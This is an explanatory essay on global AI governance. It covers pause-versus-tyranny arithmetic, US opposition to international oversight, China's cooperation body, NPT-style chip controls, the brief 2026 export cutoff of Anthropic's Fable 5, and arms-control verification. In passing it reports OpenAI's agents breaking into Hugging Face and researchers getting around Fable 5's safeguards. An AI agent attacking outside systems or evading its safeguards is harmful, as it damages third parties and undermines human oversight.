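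Another reply is that even if engineers perfected a technique that revealed only the size of a training run, governments might prefer one that showed them more. Their choice probably depends on whose secrets are at stake. States would bargain hard to protect their military sites, and large companies would lobby to protect their models. Private individuals would not take part in the negotiations, so their privacy would depend on whether their governments chose to defend it. An agreement could therefore protect state and company secrets well but personal data poorly.

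The last reply would apply even if monitoring were perfectly private. If people come to rely on AI for most serious work, including law, science and political campaigning, an authority that decides which advanced models may exist could favour models that suit it and forbid those that help its opponents. Confidential computing and better cryptography would not prevent this, because the authority would only need the power to refuse permission, not access to anyone's messages. It might help to limit what the authority may consider, allow appeals to independent courts and require several states to consent.

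### Weighing tyranny against extinction

People who oppose a pause because of tyranny are comparing two disasters, and simple arithmetic shows what their conclusion rests on. Let *p* be the chance of extinction that a successful global pause would remove, and *q* the chance of lasting tyranny that it would add. Let *b* be how bad the tyranny would be, as a fraction of how bad extinction would be. Leaving all other costs and benefits aside, the pause does more good than harm if

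*q* × *b* < *p*, or equivalently *b* < *p* / *q*.

At least one prominent opponent of an enforced global pause has argued from roughly a 1.5 per cent chance of extinction from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) and a 35 per cent chance that a pause would lead to tyranny. On these figures, even if the pause removed the whole risk of extinction, it would be a mistake unless tyranny were less than about 4 per cent as bad as extinction (1.5 / 35 ≈ 0.04), and few people who dread permanent tyranny would rate it so low.

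Hinton has put the chance of the end of humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, so a supporter might use the midpoint of 15 per cent. Some supporters also think a pause would hardly raise the risk of tyranny, which a figure of 1 per cent can represent. The table changes one input at a time.

| Extinction risk removed (*p*) | Tyranny risk added (*q*) | A pause is worthwhile if tyranny is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 35% | less than 4% as bad as extinction |
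| 15% | 35% | less than 43% as bad |
| 1.5% | 1% | less than 1.5 times as bad |
| 15% | 1% | less than 15 times as bad |

On these figures, the disagreement about tyranny matters more than the disagreement about extinction. If one accepts only the supporter's estimate of tyranny, the pause is the better choice even if tyranny is as bad as extinction. Accepting only the supporter's estimate of extinction leaves the verdict dependent on how bad one thinks tyranny would be. This is awkward for both sides, because tyranny has been studied less than extinction and neither estimate is based on measurement.

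The 35 per cent figure also rests on an unstated judgement about institutions. A world body with its own army that shuts down chip factories is very different from a treaty under which several countries inspect one another. Suppose, for illustration, that the first carries a 40 per cent risk of tyranny and the second 2 per cent. Somebody who thinks a lasting pause would need the world body nine times out of ten gets an overall risk of about 36 per cent. Somebody who thinks it would need one only one time in ten gets about 6 per cent, and the break-even point for a 1.5 per cent extinction risk rises from 4 to 26 per cent. The two could agree completely about how dangerous each institution is and still reach these different figures, because they disagree about whether inspections would be enough.

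Two further assumptions favour opposite sides. A pause might remove only part of the extinction risk, since the danger could return when the pause ended. If it removed half, every break-even point in the table would halve. Advanced AI may also help a government or company to seize power, so the risk of tyranny without a pause is not zero. If that risk were 20 per cent without a pause and 35 per cent with one, the pause would add only 15 percentage points. If tyranny were more likely without a pause than with one, the risk of tyranny would be a reason to pause.

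The chance that a pause succeeds does not affect this comparison, because it scales the harm and the benefit equally. It matters, though, because critics often add that a pause would probably fail, with research moving to secret laboratories or less careful countries. A failed attempt would cause those problems but carry little risk of world tyranny. Critics may fairly raise both dangers, but one applies mainly if the pause succeeds and the other if it fails, so neither should be given full weight in both cases.

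### Whether democracies would abandon a pause first

Supporters respond to the fear of tyranny by arguing that voters in democracies would never accept tags, raids and permanent monitoring to limit AI. If enforcing a pause came to require such measures, they argue, governments would let it lapse. On this view, a police state is unlikely even though a long pause might need one.

This argument is persuasive in calm conditions. The countries that signed the leaders' call were willing only to explore a new institution, and the American president rejects global regulation outright. The AI incidents of 2026 have led to no visible demand for monitoring private citizens.

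A disaster could make the public more willing to accept harsh measures. Bostrom imagines a world in which bombs that can destroy cities are easy to make. He expects that if a few great cities had been destroyed, the public there would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. An AI system that killed many thousands might produce a milder version of this reaction. Harris, who expects Trump and Xi to act only after such an accident, wants enforcement tools ready in advance. Critics fear that officials who prepare such powers while people are calm would use them when people are frightened and keep them afterwards. Bostrom counters that a careful system begun in a quiet period might prevent a more brutal one thrown together in a panic. Which is more likely depends partly on how often governments have given up emergency powers in the past.

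The supporters' answer also depends on voters having a clear moment at which they could refuse. Bostrom describes how surveillance could instead grow because each addition is cheap and convenient, until one more step completes it. A register of large clusters might come first, then a lower threshold, then checks on who downloads certain software. No single change would look like the choice between freedom and a pause that the answer depends on. A law that expired on a fixed date, and required a new vote before any threshold could be lowered, would at least make that choice explicit.

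The pause would also have to apply in countries where voters cannot reject what their government does. China's government already monitors its citizens extensively, and it could tighten domestic controls in the name of compliance, with other governments' approval. This would be repression within one state rather than the world tyranny critics usually describe, but it would be no better for the people living there.

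If democracies would drop a pause as soon as it became oppressive, the pause would last only as long as enforcement stayed easy. Amodei can accept this, because a pause of a year or two for extra safety research would probably end before small clusters became dangerous. But MIRI's treaty is meant to last until somebody knows how to control superintelligence, which could take decades. Its supporters cannot promise both that the ban will last that long and that governments will abandon it before enforcement becomes oppressive.

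## The case that global rules would hold back innovation

A global regulator could do harm by forbidding useful work, even if it never read private messages. This is the US government's main objection to international AI oversight. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is American, so no agreement on frontier models could work without the United States.

### The American position from Paris to Shenzhen

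Vice-President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, as GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reported. He also refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to Deseret News (2025).

A year later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to the next summit, in New Delhi. He said there, according to the official text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He still wanted existing laws updated for particular uses and sectors, and a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property, partly because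 people will not use AI they do not trust. But he thought a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and shuts developing countries out.

In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower AI development, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", though he thought the warnings exaggerated, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he called international supervision a "globalist scheme", according to Vanguard's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He also said in the speech that the government would monitor the technology and could use its existing law enforcement powers, the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

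Kratsios addressed the Security Council the next day. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said. Anews reported that he accepted international dialogue as long as it did not "drift towards global governance", and that he saw no reason to pause development.

Trump's tone has since softened a little. A week after his speech, he signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies. In November he told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it", VOA reported, but in the same remarks he repeated his opposition to global regulation. The administration therefore objects more to foreign authority over American AI than to supervision in general.

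Officials and their allies usually combine four arguments. They say that central rules cannot keep up, that people should not need permission to experiment, that elected national bodies should decide, and that restraint would let China win. Any one of these could be right even if the others are wrong.

### Whether central rules can keep up

AI changes faster than diplomats negotiate. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* points out that many of the UN's procedures date from the era of telegrams. A treaty that took five years to negotiate might regulate models that nobody used any more, and even a simple compute threshold goes out of date.

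This is an argument against international rules in particular only if negotiators have to write the technical details into the treaty and national governments are much faster, and neither is certain. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members tighten the limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new treaty. National governments can also be slow. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI when he returned to office and took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one of his own, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

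However, if a technical committee can change the rules quickly, national legislatures have less control over what they signed up to. Delegation therefore makes the rules less slow to adapt but strengthens the objection about sovereignty. This trade-off is mildest for simple duties, such as reporting serious incidents, because they do not need rewriting every time a new model comes out.

### Experiment without permission

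At the Security Council, Kratsios promised "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try a new technology by default and the law deals with any harm afterwards. The R Street Institute, which published Thierer's study, saw the same principle in Vance's Paris speech and welcomed it in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*.

One argument against requiring approval is that applicants have to say what a product is for, when its most valuable use may be one that neither they nor the officials have imagined. For example, nobody had to predict Wikipedia to get permission for the web. Officials also have more reason to refuse a product than to approve it. An official who approves a harmful product will get the blame, but one who refuses a useful product may never hear about it, because the people it would have helped do not know what they missed.

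This argument defeats a proposed rule only if the rule would stop valuable experiments. Licensing every new use of AI would do so, but a limit on the largest training runs would leave a chemist free to try an existing model on a new problem. Kratsios himself told the Delhi summit that adoption was "the critical bottleneck". If he is right, most of the gains available soon will come from spreading existing models, and a limit on the next one would sacrifice fewer gains than he suggests. His supporters can answer that a better model would make new uses possible and that nobody can put a value on unforeseen uses, but the same is true of unforeseen harms.

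The principle also works only if the harm is small enough to repair and falls on those who caused it, which gives them a reason to take care. The harm from OpenAI's experiment fell on Hugging Face. Courts could correct this by making developers pay, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, says developers already face "massive product-liability exposure". But a company cannot pay out more than it has, so liability would deter developers much less from risking the kind of disaster Amodei fears than from risking an ordinary hack.

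Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks the world abandoned out of fear. The comparison also suggests a reason for international rules. Germany closed its reactors after an accident in Japan, so poor safety in one country ended an industry in another. If an AI agent killed many people, frightened legislators might pass harsher laws than anyone is proposing today. A developer who wants light regulation therefore has a reason to want its foreign competitors to meet a minimum standard, but only if the standard prevents accidents. If it only produced paperwork, the industry would pay to comply and still face the backlash.

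### Who should decide

Kratsios told the Security Council, "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," and advised other countries to do the same. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had described the idea in more commercial terms in June. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he called it "innovation sovereignty" and measured it by a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. The argument raises a serious concern about accountability, because voters can remove a legislature that bans something useful but not an international agency that does so.

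The objection applies only to an agency that could overrule national governments. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, denied in 2025 that the UN was seeking such power. According to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, he said regulation would stay in "sovereign jurisdictions". His answer also fits the leaders' September call, which left any future institution's powers open, but it would not fit MIRI's treaty.

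National control must also be enough to protect a country's voters. The newsletter Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* complains that Kratsios never explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic that somebody abroad started with AI's help. Americans cannot vote out the foreign government that allowed it, and an international agreement is one of the few ways they could influence that government's rules.

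Elected bodies might choose international limits themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported. Her party is due to take the majorities in Congress after November's midterm elections, according to Cheslow in *'We're not the United Nations'*. The principle that Americans should govern themselves does not settle whether they should sign a treaty, though it does support letting them leave one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, which lets future voters reverse the decision to join but makes the treaty less dependable for other members.

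Country-by-country regulation can also hold back innovation. Suppose 20 countries each require a safety assessment costing $300,000. A developer that sells in all of them pays $6 million. If all 20 instead accept a single shared assessment costing $1 million, the developer saves $5 million. But if only two countries drop their own test and the other 18 require both, the bill rises to $6.4 million. With these invented figures, at least four countries must drop their own test before the developer saves money. Supporters of common standards are therefore right that such standards can lower costs, as long as governments let them replace national rules. Kratsios's advice would avoid the duplication only if most countries chose to regulate very little.

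### Losing the race

Trump's favourite argument is that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, applied it to Congress when he warned that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China. The conclusion follows if three things are true:

- slowing down would cost the United States its lead;
- China would not slow down as well;
- coming second would be worse than the dangers of going fast.

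If Congress restrained only American companies, China probably would not slow down, and the second condition would hold. A treaty would restrain both countries, so the argument works against a treaty only if China refused to sign or cheated without anyone noticing.

The evidence that China would refuse is thin. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council in 2025 that China supported a central role for the UN in AI governance, and Xi agreed with Trump in November about human control of military decisions. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI alone even with Xi's position. But supporting the UN is easy for China, and neither statement commits it to admit inspectors. It remains unknown whether Beijing would accept verified limits, and an American government that rejects such limits itself is unlikely to find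 out. Given the present state of verification, the possibility of undetected cheating is a better reason for doubt than the possibility of Chinese refusal.

The administration's other claims are also hard to reconcile with the race argument. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". A larger lead would make a short delay safer for America. Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, without waiting for permission. Yet a voluntary slowdown would help China just as much as a compulsory one of the same length. Altman answered that companies needed the government's help with international coordination, which they cannot do themselves.

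The race may also be more dangerous for the leading country than Trump's slogan implies, because a country that is ahead could still end up in a war. Nonzero argues that as one country approaches superintelligence, the other has a growing incentive to cripple its rival's AI programme by any available means.

### Open models and chips

In September, Vance said that the companies' appeals for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse". The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* interpreted this as concern that big firms wanted an advantage over competitors. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but Vance's suspicion draws attention to who would bear the cost of regulation.

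Global rules could burden developers of open-weight models more than most other developers. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Once a developer has published the weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people run. A rule that required all developers to keep these abilities would in effect ban open-weight models.

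In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for publishing AI models. He said rival states would steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mainly deprive start-ups, universities and allies. Theft is a real weakness of closed models, but a stolen copy may stay with one intelligence service, whereas any criminal with the hardware can use a published model. In 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published as models approached superintelligence.

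Chip makers object to controls on hardware. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opposed the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", which would have limited exports of advanced chips to most countries. Trump later repealed it. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), Nvidia also argued that built-in remote kill switches would help hackers. Nvidia profits from selling more chips, but the technical worry is sound. A flaw in such a switch could let an attacker shut down hospitals and banks that had never trained a model. This is a reason to leave kill switches out of a treaty, but it isn't an objection to a register of where chips are.

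### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer the most developed alternative to limiting access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, which gives people time to adapt. A model's abilities may improve in months, but hospitals and factories have to reorganise their work before a better model changes much, and they do this especially slowly where a mistake could kill someone.

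Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two kinds of policy. Nonproliferation restricts who can build or obtain powerful models, for example through licences or a ban on publishing weights. Resilience is meant to reduce the damage and make recovery easier, on the assumption that such models will spread. With email fraud, for example, a request to a model for a persuasive message often doesn't reveal whether the user is a salesman or a swindler, because both could want the same text. An email provider can see who sent the message, how many people received it and where its links lead, so it is better placed to stop the fraud.

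Narayanan and Kapoor expect nonproliferation to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They also think it makes society more fragile, because if only a few companies may build advanced models, thousands of products will depend on those models and a single flaw could affect them all. They do favour some kinds of oversight, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which help governments learn what is going wrong. Some American policy already fits their approach, such as the clearinghouses that Kratsios says the government has set up to coordinate fixes for security flaws.

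The weak point in this argument is its reliance on slow adoption for reassurance. A hospital has to adopt AI before AI can improve its work, but an AI agent can attack a victim that has adopted nothing. Hugging Face, for example, had not reorganised itself around OpenAI's agents. Slow adoption gives workers and institutions time to adjust, but it does not protect them from an attacker. Their protection depends on how quickly defenders can find and repair weaknesses.

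The July attack was partly encouraging on that measure. The victim disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, and the damage was small. More capable agents might leave defenders much less time. A short restriction could then improve resilience, for instance if a developer gave a new model to the maintainers of important software some weeks before releasing it to everyone. The organisations given early access would also get a head start on their competitors, so somebody would have to decide which ones qualified.

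## The case that oversight would shut out developing countries and rivals

A developer that gives selected organisations early access to a new model will probably choose most of them from its own country. Many governments elsewhere fear that international oversight would favour the leading countries on a larger scale, by letting them write rules in the name of safety that hold back only other countries. The US government, however, objects that global rules would hold back the United States.

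### How a safety rule can preserve a lead

According to The Korea Times, all the countries outside the United States, China and the European Union, including India, Japan and all of Africa, together have about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

Whether a rule protects the leaders depends on its form. Suppose the leading country has trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, and another country's best model took 10²⁵. If both had to keep new training below 10²⁶, the second country could cut the gap from a hundredfold to tenfold, while the leader could not train a larger model. An equal cap can therefore help whoever is behind. But if the cap were 10²⁴, as in MIRI's draft treaty, and both countries kept their existing models, the hundredfold gap would remain. Export controls on chips are even worse for the country behind, because they restrict only the buyer.

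This can happen even if the leaders are sincere. Amodei, for example, wants both a safety agreement with China and a wider American lead, so Chinese officials have some reason to connect the two.

### What China proposes

China's foreign ministry published the government's alternative, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, in July 2025. Most of the plan's 13 points concern development. China wants governments to remove "technology barriers", help the Global South build data centres and power supplies, support open-source software across borders, and set up joint laboratories and training. It wants countries to cooperate mainly through the United Nations and to respect national sovereignty.

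One point covers AI safety and calls for risk assessment, a testing system, stricter management of riskier systems, and shared information about threats. The plan has no compute threshold, no inspections and no limit on training. Its promise of openness applies only to "non-sensitive" technology, and each government could presumably decide what is sensitive. China's main economic planning body and other departments issued a second plan in July 2026. Its eight areas include data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

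China first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil and ten African states, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reported that the number of founders has since reached 38 and that China was the first to ratify. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting it, so the two dates may be mixed up.

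Anna Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS (a group of large emerging economies), examines the new organisation's terms in *Интеллектуальное большинство*. The organisation deals only with civilian AI, and none of its founders belongs to the G7 or the European Union. Each member has one vote, and decisions need a consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds majority. Sytnik warns that equal votes do not mean equal influence over how decisions are prepared. The headquarters are in Shanghai, there is no permanent independent scientific body, and no rule limits how much of the budget may come from one donor.

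KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that, the day after the signing, Xi presented the organisation as China's answer to "the call of the Global South". According to La Verità, he also used the conference to criticise restrictions on exports of advanced chips. China is the main target of those restrictions and would gain a great deal if they ended. It has also restricted its own exports of rare-earth metals. Its case for openness may still be right, but other countries would learn more from what China is willing to share than from its requests to the United States.

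### Where developing countries differ

Guterres said at the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Most developing countries would agree, but they want different things.

India wants the means to build AI itself. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris summit in February 2025 that governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where he said computing power, skilled people, data and money were scarcest. China uses similar language, but the two countries are rivals, and depending on China would hardly suit India better than depending on American companies. India has also long opposed rules that divide countries into permanent classes, and it has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory.

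Kenya and South Africa signed the leaders' call in September, so some developing countries want more oversight. Other governments mainly want to avoid choosing between China and the United States, and either side could exclude them. Kazakhstan signed the call too, but it also helped to found China's organisation and joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the technology supply chain. According to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that countries in both groups may lose their place in Pax Silica. Singapore, another member of Pax Silica, was still considering China's invitation when she wrote, and Bangladesh had chosen to be only an observer.

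### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the best-known treaty that asks most countries to give up something a few may keep. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

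Most countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to build them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without joining the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty probably wasn't the only cause of this restraint, since American protection also gave allies less reason to build a bomb.

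The record on Article IV is more mixed. The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped poorer members use radiation to treat cancer and improve crops. But the article does not specify how much help countries must give or oblige anyone to sell a reactor, and suppliers have been reluctant to export enrichment plants because they can also make material for bombs. In 2008 the main suppliers agreed to allow civilian nuclear trade with India, which had nuclear weapons and remained outside the treaty. This gave India much of the benefit that the treaty offers countries for forgoing nuclear weapons.

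Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are disappointed with its record on disarmament. The United States and Russia have far fewer warheads than at their Cold War peak, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes has given up its arsenal. Frustrated governments negotiated a separate treaty in 2017 to ban nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

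The bargain was uneven because the weaker members accepted specific duties that inspectors could check, while the stronger ones made general promises that nobody could enforce. A government offered a similar deal on AI would benefit from asking the stronger members to commit to quantities and dates.

### An NPT for AI

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed an International AI Agency in his 2024 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. A country that lost access could regain it by meeting the standards.

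Belfield's scheme is modelled on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports when the receiving country does not accept the required inspections. He thinks chips would be even easier to control than nuclear materials, because only a handful of countries, all American allies, make the essential equipment. Buyers also cannot rely on stockpiles for long, since new chips soon outperform old ones. The scheme would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

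Enforcement would grow in stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a register records who owns it. Reports from six companies would be enough to start.
2. Auditors make random checks to see whether chips have gone missing.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips. One would measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal, to confirm that it is where its owner says it is. Another would slow or stop a chip that no longer received permission to run.
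4. Exporters refuse large quantities of chips to countries outside the agency.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, might look as unfair as the NPT, and could increase tension with China, which he expects the first version of the agency to exclude. He answers that existing controls already deny China advanced chips, and his agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access. That is a reasonable answer for China, but it does not work for a country that can already buy the chips, because the agreement would only add a condition to its purchases.

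Most developing countries would gain little from Belfield's proposal. A compliant country would mainly receive permission to buy, which is worth little to a government that cannot afford the product. Belfield expects that a frontier training run in 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars. His agency would also help countries with skills and computing infrastructure, but he does not specify how much. The proposal has no counterpart to Article VI, although the leaders would have to follow the same safety standards in their own training runs.

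### How access can disappear

The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the limits. In April 2025 the government required a licence for that chip too, and in July it told Nvidia it would grant them. A buyer planning a data centre could not have predicted either decision.

Countries friendly to Washington came close to facing similar limits. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies faced few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost nothing. Everyone else faced caps, including India, Brazil, Singapore and even Poland, a member of NATO and the European Union. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the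 Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule because it "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by lawyers at Mayer Brown, describes the result more cautiously as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

In June 2026 the government went further and cut off access to AI models themselves. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either version anywhere in the world. To comply, Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, as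 it announced that day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied, based on its own tests, that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could find the same software flaws. If that is right, the order did little to keep this particular ability from China.

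Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets officials require a licence when they see an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Both grounds are open to challenge, because the department had long advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export, and the second provision covers particular countries rather than all foreigners. Harvard Law Review adds that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights. The government could reply that rivals can train their own models on large numbers of such answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

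On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the export control bureau later told Congress that other departments had not carried out a review and that none was required.

The interruption was short, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, but a single department cut off users in both friendly and hostile countries from a product within hours. It did so without any international agreement, so foreign users are already exposed to this risk. An agreement could reduce or increase the risk, depending on whether it gave them any right to continued access.

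### Sharing benefits without dangerous capabilities

A guarantee of access could defeat the purpose of the rules. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI has the same problem, since a model that finds flaws in a bank's software so that the bank can fix them may also help a thief. The risk varies with what countries share:

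| What a country receives | Can the supplier take it back? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model that runs abroad | Yes, within hours | Users get around the safeguards |
| Advanced chips | Not easily, unless they have a remote lock | The owner trains a dangerous model |
| Published model weights | No | Anyone can remove the safeguards |
| Skills and equipment for testing models | Skills, no; equipment, sometimes | Testers learn how to misuse a model |

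The top three rows show why a bargain is hard to reach. Suppliers feel safest providing access they can cut off, which is the least dependable kind for recipients. Skills for testing models are a partial exception, because they last, are fairly safe to share, and let a government judge foreign models without relying on the supplier's word. China's plan calls for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments, and the leaders' call is for trusted evaluation in every region, so testing skills may be the easiest benefit to agree on, although they would not give anyone a better model.

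Suppliers can also share a restricted version of a powerful model, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5. To win back approval, the company added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The stronger version went only to trusted partners, and the first to regain it were American. A hospital in Nairobi may need help finding flaws in its computers as badly as one in Boston, so a fair scheme would need to admit foreign defenders on the same terms as American ones.

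Narrow scientific tools such as AlphaFold 2 offer another way to share benefits, because they can help a laboratory study proteins without helping it break into computers. Some biological tools could still help design a dangerous virus.

Funding would let countries choose for themselves. Belfield notes that a French government commission proposed a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest before the Paris summit, along with a "1% AI" scheme to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries. At current costs, the fund might pay for one or two leading models. It would achieve more if it bought computing time and training for many countries.

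None of these schemes would protect a country from a sudden cut-off unless the supplier gave up some control. An agreement could let the supplier cut off access immediately in an emergency but require it to justify the decision to the other members within a week. Under that rule, the US government would have had to explain its June order by the 19th, while the models were still offline.

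## Why arms inspections expose secrets, and when states accept them

A country that accepts limits on AI in return for chips or models will have to prove that it is complying, and in doing so it may reveal more than it intended. Rival states have faced this problem with warships, missiles, biological weapons and nuclear reactors, so there is a century of evidence on whether they can check on each other without spying.

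### Too little monitoring or too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states refuse unrestricted inspections. Rivals in an expensive arms race could often agree on the same balance of power without paying for the weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked.

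They argue that monitoring must detect cheating often enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring side would not gain more by exploiting what it learned, for instance in an attack, than by keeping the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

A small example shows how this can happen. Its numbers are invented, and it is much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's own model. Suppose that a state would gain 4 by cheating and lose 10 if caught. Let *m*, between 0 and 1, be the level of monitoring, and let it equal the chance of detection. Cheating doesn't pay if

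10*m* ≥ 4, or *m* ≥ 0.40.

Monitoring also leaks secrets. Suppose the leaks cost the inspected state 20*m*², so that the damage grows faster than the monitoring as inspectors reach more sensitive rooms. If the deal is otherwise worth 3 to that state, it will accept only if

20*m*² ≤ 3, or *m* ≤ 0.39.

The inspectors need a monitoring level of at least 0.40 and the host will allow at most 0.39, so there is no deal. If the host can halve the leakage, to 10*m*², it can accept monitoring up to about 0.55, and any level from 0.40 to 0.55 works. This makes a deal possible even though neither side trusts the other more and cheating is as tempting as before.

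The result also depends on whether anyone punishes cheats. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a cheat expected to be punished only half the times it was caught, the expected penalty would fall from 10 to 5, and *m* would have to be at least 0.80. The host would then have to prevent more than three-quarters of the original leakage for any deal to be possible.

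In Coe and Vaynman's own model, two states bargain over many rounds. One of them may secretly try to build a weapon, and in each round the attempt succeeds with probability λ. Success reveals itself, because the owner wants to use the weapon as leverage. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ. The chance that it comes to light is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ), which is 0.46 if λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.4. The state will not cheat in secret if

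δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here *S* is the largest reward for compliance that the state could lose, *G* is how much better off it would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, *k* is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts later gains and losses.

Surprisingly, if monitoring leaked nothing useful, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. This argument is most plausible when the responding side has given nothing up. Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both sides can arm, but a country that had dispersed its AI researchers under a treaty might respond more slowly than one that had never stopped its research.

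### Battleships and missiles

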